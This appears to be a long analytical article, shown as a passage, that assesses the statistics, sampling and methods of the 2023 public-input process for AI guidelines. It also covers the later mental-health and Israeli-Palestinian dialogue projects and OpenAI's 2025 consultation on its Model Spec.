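| High school as highest qualification | 28% | 49–52% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 10% | 30–31% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 24–26% |

The education gap may be partly due to how the question grouped people. When the team recruited through Prolific again in 2024, 30 percent gave high school as their highest qualification, so the 2023 samples may have counted people who had started college but not finished.

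Because the sample had too few Hispanic participants, the published figures don't show how Hispanic people, nearly a fifth of the population, feel about the guidelines. Only 7% of the 1,000 participants, about 70 people, were Hispanic. The team wanted at least 100 in each segment, so it put them in a segment called "Other" with Asian and mixed-race participants. A sample that matched the country would have had about 190 Hispanic voters, enough for their own segment.

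Konya and colleagues list recruitment among the limitations of their process, which works only for populations that are mostly online and comfortable with technology. They suggest voice calls, links to the messaging apps people already use, and local staff to help people take part. OpenAI reported that most of the other teams in the grant program also struggled to reach people with poor access to technology, and that some found their online recruits unusually optimistic about AI.

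### Correcting for attitudes to AI

People who were more optimistic about AI were more likely to support the guidelines. Among voters on the medical guidelines, 87 percent of those more excited than concerned about AI were in favor, compared with 54 percent of those more concerned than excited. The sample had three times as many people from the first group as it should have and half as many from the second, so the overall support figure came out too high.

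The benchmark is a national survey from the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the survey's results beside those of earlier and later years. The correction multiplies support in each group by that group's share of the population and adds the products.

| Attitude to AI | Support | Share of sample | Points added | Share of US adults | Points added |
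|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited | 87% | 31% | 27.0 | 10% | 8.7 |
| Equally excited and concerned | 78% | 43% | 33.5 | 36% | 28.1 |
| More concerned | 54% | 26% | 14.0 | 52% | 28.1 |
| Total | | 100% | 74.6 | 98% | 64.9 |

The first total matches the published 75 percent. The second is 65 percent, or 66 percent after adjusting for the 2 percent of Pew's respondents who gave no answer. Opposition rises from 12 to 18 percent by the same method, and the rest are unsure. About two-thirds of the public would still support the guidelines.

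Konya and colleagues published this breakdown themselves and warned that true support could be "as much as 10% lower" than they measured. They listed three assumptions behind the estimate: that Pew's figures are exact, that attitudes had not changed since Pew's survey, and that excitement about AI is the only characteristic that needs correcting.

The timing matters less than it might have. Pew found that the share of concerned Americans rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Corrected support would be 70 percent with the December shares. Concern has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since August 2023, and the June 2026 shares give 66 percent again.

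The third assumption is false, but some of the other errors work in the opposite direction. The sample had too many non-religious people and too many people without a college education, and both groups were less likely than others to support the medical guidelines. Correcting for either religion or education alone would raise support by one or two points. The three corrections can't be added together because the characteristics overlap, but someone with the project's public data could correct for all of them at once.

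The calculation also assumes that worried people on Prolific vote like worried people elsewhere, which the team doesn't list as an assumption. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) notes that people who take many surveys may differ from those who don't. Giving more weight to the worried people on the panel doesn't bring in the opinions of people who distrust AI enough to avoid online studies about it.

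The team published the breakdown by attitude only for medical advice, where it considered the problem most severe. The other two samples were about as unrepresentative in attitude. If the link between attitude and support was equally strong there, a similar correction would lower support to about 72 percent for the war guidelines and about 69 percent for the vaccine guidelines.

### The segment the team left out

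Bridging support for the medical guidelines was 70 percent, the lowest support in any segment by age, gender, religion, race, education or party. If the segments had also included attitude to AI, bridging support would have been 54 percent, the level among people more concerned than excited about AI.

That segment was large enough to include, with about 250 voters, more than twice the team's minimum. The margin of error on its 54 percent is about 6 points either way, and the 16-point difference is too large to be due to chance. The segment was a quarter of the voters in the sample but is slightly more than half in the country.

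The team could object to segmenting by attitude to AI because it is an opinion, and too close to the subject of the vote. A researcher who can define segments by opinion can make bridging support as low as she likes. She could even make it zero by putting everyone who dislikes the guidelines in one segment. Age and race don't have this problem because they don't depend on what people think of a chatbot.

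But political party is also a matter of opinion, and the team used it as a segment in all three votes. The search for common ground came from peace mediation, where the sides in the dispute must agree. In a dispute over what AI assistants should do, people who welcome AI and people who fear it resemble opposing sides more than men and women do. A majority of the concerned voters backed the guidelines, so most of that segment were not opponents.

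Konya and colleagues noted in 2023 that their formulas work for any way of forming groups. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), a project on mental health, also grouped participants by their excitement about AI and how often they used it. The sample was no more representative than before, though. It was 6 percent Hispanic, and only 19 percent of participants were more concerned than excited about AI.

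### The lowest of 19 uncertain figures

Each bridging figure is the lowest of 19 percentages, one per segment. The smallest segments had little more than 100 people. If 70 percent of a random sample of 100 people support something, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, and the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points either way. The margin for all 1,000 voters is less than 3 points.

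Errors of this size tend to make the minimum across segments too low. Suppose true support was 75 percent in all 19 segments. Some measured figures would be too high and others too low, and the minimum would be one of the low ones. With segments the size of those in the medical vote, and independent errors, the lowest figure would average about 69 or 70 percent. The published bridging support was 70 percent.

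The groups did differ in the medical vote, where men and women were 10 points apart with around 500 voters each, a gap far too large to be chance. But when the lowest support in any group is 5 points below the overall figure, that isn't evidence of disagreement by itself, because sampling error would produce such a gap even if support were the same in every group. In the drafting stage, selecting the highest-ranked answers favored those whose scores were too high by luck. In the final vote, sampling error tends to make bridging support look slightly lower than it was for the groups the team chose.

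The least supportive segment is also hard to identify. On wars and conflicts, support was lowest among religious people who aren't Christian, at 75 percent with a margin of error of about 8 points, but Republicans were close at 77 percent. On vaccines, Republicans were lowest at 72 percent, but people aged 35 to 44 were at 73 percent. A different set of voters could easily have reversed either order. Publishing a margin of error beside each figure would have made this clear.

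These margins assume random sampling, but the Prolific samples were not random. They account for chance in who took part but not for the shortage of Hispanic or worried participants, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### An objection that cuts across every group

In every session, a small group rejected any restriction on what an AI assistant may answer. Bridging support protects only minorities that the segments can identify, so it may not protect this group.

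Suppose people who seriously object to a restriction make up 8 percent of every segment, and everyone else accepts it. The restriction then scores 92 under the max-min rule, which uses the lowest support in any segment. If the same 8 percent all belonged to one small religious segment, the score would fall sharply. The score depends on how the objectors are distributed across segments, regardless of how many there are or how strongly they object.

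Segmenting voters by how they voted might identify the people who reject every restriction, but strictly requiring a minimum level of support from every segment would then let them veto any restriction. That includes the rule against helping with explosives and killing, which 90 percent of voters supported. The process has to overrule this group to adopt any rules.

A support figure doesn't have to hide the objections of people who disagreed. A yes-or-no vote counts a mild doubt and a deep conviction equally. Inclusive.AI, another team in the grant program, gave participants voting tokens to spread across several statements, so they could put more on those that mattered most to them. OpenAI reported that participants found methods that show strength of feeling while giving everyone an equal say more democratic and fair. The 2023 team could also have published the number of people who objected,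 and their reasons, beside the guidelines.

The opposition figures probably combine people who wanted opposite things. The published breakdown implies that voters more concerned than excited about AI cast more than half of the votes against the medical guidelines. Some of them may have thought that an assistant shouldn't discuss medicine at all, while the anti-restriction group wanted it to answer everything. Changing the text to satisfy either group would probably have lost votes from the other.

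### Opinions that change from day to day

OpenAI reported that many of the ten teams found that public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day". It did not say which teams or how large the changes were. Some of the changes may have been sampling error, since two random samples of 100 people can differ by 12 or 13 points even if nobody changes their mind.

The team held one final vote on each set of guidelines, so it can't say whether support would have been the same a month later. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose 14 points in less than eight months and then hardly changed for three years. Support for rules about wars might be less steady, because a new war could change what people want to know and which sources they trust.

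A second vote would have been cheap, because recruiting another 1,000 people cost about $6,000 at the project's rates. A difference of more than about 4 points between the two votes would have been unlikely to arise by chance. Asking some of the original voters again would have shown how many of them had changed their answers, which can happen even when the total stays the same.

OpenAI concluded that a public process should capture values that rarely change and be repeated often enough to detect changes in people's views. All three sets of guidelines open with a clause calling for regular updates, but none gives a date for the next update.

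### Whether people wrote the answers

ChatGPT was already popular when the 2023 sessions took place, and participants worked unsupervised on their own computers, so any of them could have asked it to write an answer. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the alarm about AI in online surveys confuses this kind of help with programs that complete whole surveys on their own, which are much harder to run unnoticed. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful because the two problems would affect different parts of the project.

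The most direct evidence on AI help comes from the same platform and period. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the cases. More than half of the assisted submissions involved subjective answers, such as attitudes and preferences, which are what a collective dialogue collects. Workers were paid for nearly all the assisted submissions, even when the instructions banned AI, so they risked little by using it.

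Estimates based on written answers are far higher. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34 percent of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform admitted using AI for open-ended questions. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45 percent of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on one open question. Copying isn't proof of AI use, and the 34 percent is the share of people who had ever used AI this way, not the share of answers written with it. Sehgal and colleagues counted all types of study, many with little or no writing, and could not see other chatbots. So the rate in a session built around written answers was probably above 1 percent, but nobody knows by how much.

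Even a low rate of AI-generated answers could affect the guidelines because of how the team selected answers. Rilla and colleagues note that such answers vary less than human ones and can mask differences between individuals. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article from Stanford's business school (Zulkey, 2024), calls them "suspiciously nice". Polite, balanced text is likely to do well in a ranking that favors answers nobody dislikes. If a chatbot wrote 3 percent of the 273 answers, those eight answers could fill most of a top ten. GPT-4 would then have drafted rules from text written by another AI, and that text would have counted as evidence of public opinion in the justification score.

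There is no proof that participants used AI to write their answers, but the one answer the team published as the basis for a clause reads very differently from those in the vaccine results table. It asks the AI to "emphasize the importance of consulting with a qualified healthcare professional", while people in the table wrote things like "Only information provided by the AMA". A careful participant could have written the longer answer, so its style alone doesn't show that AI wrote it. Konya and colleagues describe no check for AI-written text. Prolific released its own first check in May 2025, according to its *Authenticity checks*.

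The final vote was much less exposed to chatbot use. It consisted mainly of yes-or-no choices, where a chatbot saves little effort, and the consumer tools that can take a whole survey unaided arrived later. Even in 2026 they seem to be rare on Prolific. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gave respondents tests designed to catch such programs. Six percent failed on Prolific and 41 percent in a sample from Amazon Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 percent of people supervised in person. The difference between Prolific and the supervised group was not statistically significant. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) put the share of AI agents at 1 percent or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Prolific employees co-wrote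 that study, though Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes an outside researcher who called it "rigorous".

If programs had cast 6 percent of the votes on the medical guidelines and always voted yes, support among the real people would have been 73 percent instead of 75. The correction for attitudes to AI is about five times as large as that difference.

### No rival text went to a vote

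The experiments do not show how much of the support is due to the process. Voters saw one set of guidelines per topic and said whether they supported it. They did not vote on guidelines written by GPT-4 without public input or by an AI company's staff. They also did not vote on the first draft, so the effect of the experts and the second dialogue on support is unknown.

A sensible set of guidelines written in an afternoon might have received as much support. The most popular clauses in the vaccine guidelines required the AI to admit its limits, recommend a medical professional and link to its sources, and GPT-4 could probably have produced all of these without help. Such rules would likely receive broad support whether or not the method works. If GPT-4's unaided guidelines had also received 75 percent support, the process would have to be justified by people's right to take part, because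 it wouldn't have produced a more acceptable text.

In a simple test, the team could have randomly assigned voters to one of several sets of guidelines, shown in the same format without naming the author, and compared the results. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,200 voters per set, or roughly $7,000 in recruitment. A cheaper version would use Remesh's pair choice vote to ask people which of two sets they prefer.

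Who runs the vote also matters. The team that designed the method also wrote the teaching material and the guidelines, and it measured support for the guidelines on a platform that belongs to the lead author's company. An outside pollster could have run the final vote on a panel like Pew's. Pew recruits its panel members instead of letting people sign up, and in 2023 it lent tablets to those without internet access at home. This would also have dealt with most of the sampling problems, but it would have cost much more per person.

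Konya and colleagues respond to such criticism that they built a proof of concept in three months, and that many decision processes in regular use have "far more limitations". This is a fair defense of trying the method, since the usual alternative was for a company to write the rules without a public vote. But it doesn't show that the public would have preferred the team's guidelines to the company's, which the team could have asked the 1,000 people in the final session.

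## Later versions: voting on goals, and a test among peacebuilders

A quarter of the voters did not support the 2023 medical guidelines, and the vote can't show why. Some may have wanted a different outcome for users, while others may have wanted the same outcome but doubted that these rules would produce it. The team's 2024 project on mental health, *Chain of Alignment*, started from the idea that people often agree on the outcome even when they doubt the rules.

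### What a vote on a rule mixes together

Konya and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, a member of the public who judges a chatbot's replies to a user in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive, so she prefers the reply that she thinks gives the best odds. But she has no medical training and little context, and a well-meant reply can backfire. Her vote therefore depends on both what she wants and her guess about which reply will achieve it. Another voter who wants the same thing but guesses differently may vote against her, and their votes will then look like a disagreement about goals.

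The researchers call this normative-empirical conflation, which means mixing judgments about what should happen with predictions about what will happen. It matters to them because they want to measure the public's will. In their 2023 work on deliberative technology, Konya and colleagues adapted a definition from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which a person's will is the final preference, after deliberation, that determines a voluntary act. A preference based on a wrong forecast is a poor guide to will in this sense.

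In simplified form, their formula for one person's support for a rule is

support = *v*(1)*d*(1) + *v*(2)*d*(2) + ... + *v*(*N*)*d*(*N*)

Here *v*(*j*) is how much the person wants objective *j*, and *d*(*j*) is how much she expects the rule to raise or lower the chance of achieving it. Suppose the rule is that the AI gives a user in crisis only a helpline number. Alice and another voter, Bob, want the same two things to the same degree. The numbers in this example are invented.

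| Objective | How much both want it | Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user stays safe | 1 | +10 points | 0 | +6 points |
| The user feels heard | 0.5 | −4 points | −20 points | −4 points |
| Support for the rule | | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

Alice would vote for the rule and Bob against it. If they used the experts' forecast instead of their own, both would mildly support it. The new process therefore has the public vote only on normative objectives, which are the outcomes and values it wants the AI to serve. Experts make the forecasts and write the rules, which describe behavior that anyone can observe in a reply.

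Replacing the forecasts with the experts' numbers can't settle a conflict of values. If Bob gave "feels heard" a weight of 3, his support would still be 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06. The method also works only if voters accept the experts as forecasters. Mental health is probably an easier case than vaccines, where part of the public distrusts the experts.

### How the public chose the objectives

The team interviewed mental health experts and, on their advice, sorted queries by the risk to the user. Informational queries include factual questions and passing moods that don't meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Non-urgent queries may be clinical but involve problems that have little effect on daily life. High-risk queries involve imminent danger of harm or a condition that seriously limits the person's ability to function.

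About 600 members of the public and seven experts took part, with the public split roughly evenly between two collective dialogues. In the first dialogue, participants shared experiences, weighed trade-offs, and then named good outcomes, bad outcomes, and values that should limit how the AI pursues them. They wrote more than 1,000 statements. About ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted how the others would have voted. GPT-4 worked only from statements whose max-min bridging agreement was above about 50 percent.

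The 2023 description had no such minimum. But even with the threshold, small segments' scores were still based on few votes. People aged 18 to 24 cast only about one vote per statement.

The experts then spent up to two hours on a video call revising GPT-4's text to make the objectives easy to interpret and keep them consistent with what participants had said. Their task was narrower than that of the doctors in 2023, who could propose new clauses on any question. OpenAI's Teddy Lee had described much the same division of labor in his 2024 talk.

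In the second dialogue, participants voted on each objective, ranked the objectives, and voted on the whole set. An objective was kept only if it had more than 75 percent overall support and more than 66 percent bridging support. Konya and colleagues admit that these thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary", but the 2023 process had none. Of its 38 clauses, nine had less than 75 percent overall support and another had exactly 75 percent. The ban on treatment advice, with 63 percent, would have been dropped, which would have removed much of the confusion over the feverish child's medicine.

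The final set for each domain contained five to seven each of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Overall support for the sets ranged from 96 to 98 percent, and bridging support from 92 to 96 percent. The segments now included attitude to AI and household income.

These results are much less sensitive to the sample than the earlier ones. The participants were again more optimistic about AI than the national population, but if no segment's support is below 92 percent, weighting the segments by their national shares can't bring the total below 92. The same kind of correction lowered support for the medical guidelines from 75 to about 65 percent. The figures for small segments are still less precise than the 3-point margin the team gives for bridging support. About 57 of the 300 voters would have been more concerned than excited about AI, and a result of 92 percent among 57 people has a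 margin of about 7 points.

### How experts turned objectives into rules

The experts looked at example replies and explained which ones served the objectives, and GPT-4 drafted rules from their explanations. The experts also proposed their own rules after rating replies. The team then worked with the experts to merge and shorten the list, leaving 9 to 27 rules per domain. The table paraphrases some of the published pairs.

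| Domain | Objective | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | The user understands the issue or diagnosis better | Try to include vetted studies or websites |
| Non-urgent | The user doesn't form a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health | Never promise that a recommendation will improve symptoms |
| High-risk | The user avoids impulsive actions | Avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as a breakup |
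| High-risk | Compassion | Acknowledge the user's distress immediately |

A developer can't check a reply against "the user avoids impulsive actions", because the outcome comes later and may never be known. Unsolicited advice about a breakup is easy to spot in a reply, so a developer could apply rules about that kind of behavior more directly than the 2023 clauses.

Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. A rule's score for one objective is the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt. If five of seven say it helps and one says it hurts, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The rules' average scores across all the objectives in a domain ran from 0.13 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.35. An average near 0.35 can still reflect full agreement, since a rule that every expert thinks helps six of 18 objectives and doesn't affect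 the rest would score 0.33.

The average can also hide harm. A rule that helps ten of 18 objectives and damages the one that voters ranked highest would score 0.50. The team had the voters' ranking but weighted every objective equally, reasoning that nearly everyone supported all of them. But people can support two objectives and still disagree about which matters more when they conflict. For non-urgent queries, one objective is that the user feels validated and reassured, and another is that the reply avoids a clinically inaccurate view of mental health. A reply that validates a mistaken belief meets the first objective at the expense of the second. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) describes a related tension, strongest in mental health, between optimizing for engagement and protecting long-term wellbeing.

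### How well a language model graded the replies

GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, rated how well each reply followed each rule on a five-point scale from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The reply's grade is the average of these ratings, weighted by the rules' scores:

grade = (*g*(1)*s*(1) + ... + *g*(*n*)*s*(*n*)) / (*s*(1) + ... + *s*(*n*))

where *g* is the rating and *s* the rule's score. If three rules have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a reply gets 1, 0.5 and −1 on them, its grade is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A company could use such grades to train a model, to block bad replies, or to test a model before release.

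Mental health experts then rated 65 replies on how well they served the objectives. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's grades was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect match. The AUC was 0.964, which means that GPT-4o would grade a reply the experts rated positively above one they rated negatively about 96 percent of the time. With only 65 replies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.90.

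This is good evidence that a language model can apply the experts' rules at scale and reach similar verdicts. But both sides of the comparison rest on expert opinion. Nobody tracked what happened to users who received such replies, so the half of the method that the researchers call empirical contains forecasts rather than observed outcomes.

The experts' scoring of rules also added little accuracy. When Konya and colleagues gave every rule the same weight, the correlation was 0.833, a difference too small to matter with 65 replies. They didn't report results from having GPT-4o grade replies directly against the objectives, without rules, though they suggest it for later work. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same choice between rules and judgment in the document that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its models. Rules are predictable and easy to evaluate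 but miss situations nobody foresaw, while judgment can adapt to them.

Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated the effect of each rule as independent of the others and didn't check whether the resulting behavior complies with the law. Nor did they measure how accurately the model sorts queries into domains. A high-risk message misclassified as informational would have received the wrong rules.

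The researchers also tested whether AI could replace the experts who forecast what a rule will do. GPT-4 agreed with individual experts about as well as they agreed with one another, but less well than the pooled view of several experts did. The researchers expect better models to outperform the pooled view, and they see this as a way to supervise AI whose effects people can't understand. If AI did replace the experts, the vote on objectives would be the main human check, since a model already does the grading.

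### Whether the new method explains the higher support

Konya and colleagues contrast the 96 to 98 percent with 76 percent support for a mental health policy from the 2023 process, and suspect that separating wishes from forecasts made the difference. The comparison is weak because the published 2023 results include no separate policy on mental health, and the only matching figure is for a single medical clause on mental health crises. A rule from that run is also a poor baseline, because the medical voters gave several rules less support than other voters gave the corresponding rules.

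Even with a better baseline, people would find general objectives easier to accept than rules. Few voters would oppose compassion or want users to develop harmful stereotypes. The researchers write that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies", and they see this as the benefit of the method, since it uncovers agreement that different forecasts had hidden. A skeptic could answer that the method only moves the disagreement to the rules, which the public doesn't vote on.

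One expert rule shows how that might happen. In high-risk cases, the AI should give enough detail for the user to act on a recommendation immediately, for example by explaining muscle relaxation for insomnia step by step. In 2023, 63 percent of voters supported the ban on treatment advice. Some of them would probably object to the experts' rule while supporting every objective behind it. They may have misjudged what such advice does, or they may not want a machine to act as a therapist whatever the results. Participants could have expressed the second objection as a value, but only if they had anticipated the rule.

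The project includes a little evidence for the diagnosis. The team asked the experts whether they personally supported each rule before they judged it against the objectives. It then measured a rule's usefulness by how closely the replies' scores on it tracked the experts' overall ratings. On average, usefulness had a correlation of −0.17 with personal support and 0.23 with the score against the objectives. If even experts' approval of a rule is a poor signal, the public's is unlikely to be better. But with at most 27 rules in a domain, most of these correlations could be chance, and in the high-risk domain the score against the objectives had almost no correlation with usefulness (0.006).

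A direct test would randomly split voters into two groups and show both the same rules, but show the experts' forecasts to only one group. If people oppose rules mainly because they misjudge the effects, support should be clearly higher in the group that sees the forecasts. About 250 people per group would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference, and recruiting them would cost around $3,000 at 2023 rates. The vote would also finally show what the public thinks of the rules.

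### The same tools during a war

Before the mental health paper came out, some of the same researchers had taken the process back to the setting that inspired it. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues ran dialogues with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of Israeli and Palestinian peace organizations. The participants were peacebuilders writing joint statements, not rules for an AI. The design is still relevant to AI guidelines because mistrust forced the team to deal with weaknesses it had only listed in 2023.

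The team treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three sides, because the last group might not fully identify with either of the others. Each side began with its own dialogue. Israeli Jews went first because the opening group had to start without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organizers thought the more powerful side should take that risk.

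In these dialogues, participants named the red lines they would not let the other side cross and those they would not cross themselves. For each of the top three lines that Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza drew for each other, the other side had a related line for itself. For example, Palestinians ruled out calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews independently ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The organizers shared these results with everyone before the joint session. This partly answers the objection that software can't speed up trust, although the trust came more from a slower sequence of meetings than from the software.

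After each round, a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders discussed the results, a step the 2023 process lacked. One red line for Israeli Jews was any justification of the October 7 attack. Some people worried that this would prevent discussion of the attack's causes. The group agreed that justifying the attack means claiming it was morally right, while explaining it means only analyzing why it happened. A Remesh vote on the original sentence would not have produced that distinction.

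### Joint reviews and the wording of statements

The 2023 process had no later step for checking how the facilitators explained the issue or which reasons they showed to voters. In the peacebuilding project, representatives of each side reviewed every message and question before participants saw it, every statement before the final vote, and the results afterward. Most of the people who processed the data were based in the United States and Britain, but the team included Israelis and Palestinians.

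An AI company could copy this by having people who welcome AI and people who fear it approve the teaching material together. Reviewers can still share a blind spot, and someone has to choose them, but slanted material would at least need approval from the people it was likely to disadvantage.

The team also changed how GPT-4 wrote. It first extracted the distinct ideas from the answers selected by either the max-min rule or the filter modeled on Community Notes, then had to phrase each idea in participants' own words. Language experts compared the results with the original answers. They might have objected to the vaccine clause published in 2023, which had turned advice for one situation into a rule for all.

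To choose the prompts, the team had native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic compare sets of statements without knowing which version of the software had produced them. They always preferred the version with prompts and examples in their own language. This small test shows that the examples in a prompt can affect the output. The 2023 project had left open whether its two example clauses did so.

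### Equal weight and a vote without AI

About 120 people joined the final dialogue, and the team expected the sides to differ in size. It didn't want to turn people away to even out the numbers, so it calculated results in ways that give each side the same influence. For example, if one side had 70 participants and the other two had 25 each, a simple count would give the largest side 58 percent of the votes, whereas averaging the three sides' results would give it a third of the weight.

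Every participant voted on every statement on a five-point scale and then ranked the statements. As in the final votes of 2023, the results included no predicted opinions. The team summarized the rankings, which were new, in two ways. The Dowdall score gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on, then averages the scores across the three sides. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first places. The table shows shortened versions of the ten statements the team published.

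| Addressed to | Statement | Lowest agreement on any side | Dowdall score | Instant-runoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 | 1 |
| World leaders | Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 | 2 |
| World leaders | International fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 | 3 |
| World leaders | Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 | 4 |
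| World leaders | Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 | 5 |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Residents | Demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 | 2 |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 0.49 | 3 |
| Residents | Recognize both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% | 0.43 | 4 |
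| Residents | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 | 5 |

The ceasefire demand's score of 0.88 means that at least three-quarters of participants, averaged across the sides, ranked it first. Among the lower-ranked statements, agreement was a poor guide to priority. The statement on self-determination had the most agreement of all ten but ranked fourth of five, while the one on occupation had the least but ranked second. The 2023 votes did not measure which clauses mattered most.

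The ranking also depends on the formula. Instant runoff ranked recognition of trauma second among the demands, while the Dowdall score ranked it last.

The lowest agreement was taken from only three groups, compared with 19 segments in 2023, so random variation had fewer opportunities to lower the figure. But the groups were small. On a side with 40 people, one person changes the result by 2.5 points. The five-point scale could have separated firm from mild support, but the published figures combine "agree" and "strongly agree".

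### How much the 84 percent proves

Konya and colleagues call their paper a case study and list several limitations. They could run few controlled experiments, so they can't say which part of the process produced the agreement. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, whose views may differ greatly from those of the Israeli and Palestinian publics. Nobody reviewed the machine translations of participants' answers during the live joint session. People without reliable internet access could not take part.

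The joint dialogue also covered a range of topics, but the team published only statements meant for an outside audience, without figures for each side, because it feared that someone could use the rest to sow division. This is a reasonable precaution in a war, but it means that readers can't tell how many statements failed or which side hesitated over occupation. The minimum of 84 percent applies only to the ten published statements that succeeded.

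ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) describes some of the disagreements. Jewish Israelis emphasized relationships and trauma, while Palestinians emphasized justice, self-determination and an end to the occupation. Participants also disagreed on strategy, and 53 percent preferred to pressure leaders while 42 percent preferred to build public support first.

The choice of topics made agreement easier. The team chose them by asking what ALLMEP and its members could act on. The demand with the highest minimum agreement, 94 percent, was to include civil society organizations in peacebuilding discussions, and the people voting worked for such organizations. Their support is no doubt sincere, but it is weak evidence that the method can bridge a divide. Agreement on ending the occupation is stronger evidence because it was probably harder for some participants to accept.

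One demand has since come closer to being met, with the launch of an international fund in 2026, around the time of the G7 summit in Évian. ALLMEP (2026) credits peacebuilders with shaping the plan that leaders had before them. But ALLMEP had argued for better funding of peacebuilders since its founding more than two decades earlier, so the dialogues may have added little to its existing campaign.

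A vote by the Israeli and Palestinian publics would be a harder test. Konya and colleagues noted that no representative online panel existed for the West Bank and Gaza, and proposed telephone and in-person interviews for the final vote. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) reports that ALLMEP began a public phase in Israel in 2025 and planned to start one that June in Palestine, using the first online panel there, built with Remesh. ALLMEP's *Paris Peace Forum 2025* (2025) reports that the network presented polling of Israelis, Palestinians and Americans on diplomatic routes to ending the conflict later that year. The Paris Peace Forum gives the number of peacebuilders in the first phase as 420, while ALLMEP gives it as just over 140.

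## Whether the guidelines shaped any AI system, and what authority they could claim

There is no public evidence that OpenAI adopted any of the 38 clauses. The company drew general lessons from the project, later consulted the public with a different method, and left the final decision on its rules to its own staff.

### From the grant program to the Model Spec

In January 2024, OpenAI promised a system for collecting public input on model behavior and encoding it into its products, and formed a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build the system. It also said it would keep working with the grant teams and run pilots that used their prototypes to steer its models. The announcement cited the Remesh project for its lessons about polarized groups and trust in processes that use AI, but didn't commit the company to the project's guidelines on medicine, wars or vaccines.

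Four months later OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the draft reflected its existing documentation, its research and its experience in designing model behavior. OpenAI called the document a complement to its collective alignment work, which suggests that public input had not yet gone into the text.

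OpenAI released a revised Model Spec in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. In August 2025, 19 months after the original promise, it published the results of a consultation with about 1,000 people.

### How OpenAI consulted the public in 2025

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their native language. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four AI replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, and scored and wrote criteria for a good reply. OpenAI had picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply.

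The researchers then built a Model Spec Ranker, a language model that ranked the same sets of four replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Four replies form six pairs. If the 80 percent figure counts pairs, a typical participant and the ranker ordered nearly five of them the same way, compared with an average of three for a random ranking. But the figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI warned that a different model might interpret it differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its judgments. That training could produce agreement with the public even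 where the Model Spec is vague.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher saw that people would want the AI to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But a researcher can't read every response as the number of participants grows.

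Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. In its *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025, OpenAI attributed several improvements in the Model Spec to public input from this process. This is the clearest documented case of a public consultation changing OpenAI's rules, but the method differed from the 2023 one at almost every step.

| | One run of the 2023 process | OpenAI's 2025 consultation |
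|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 or 1,600 people in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
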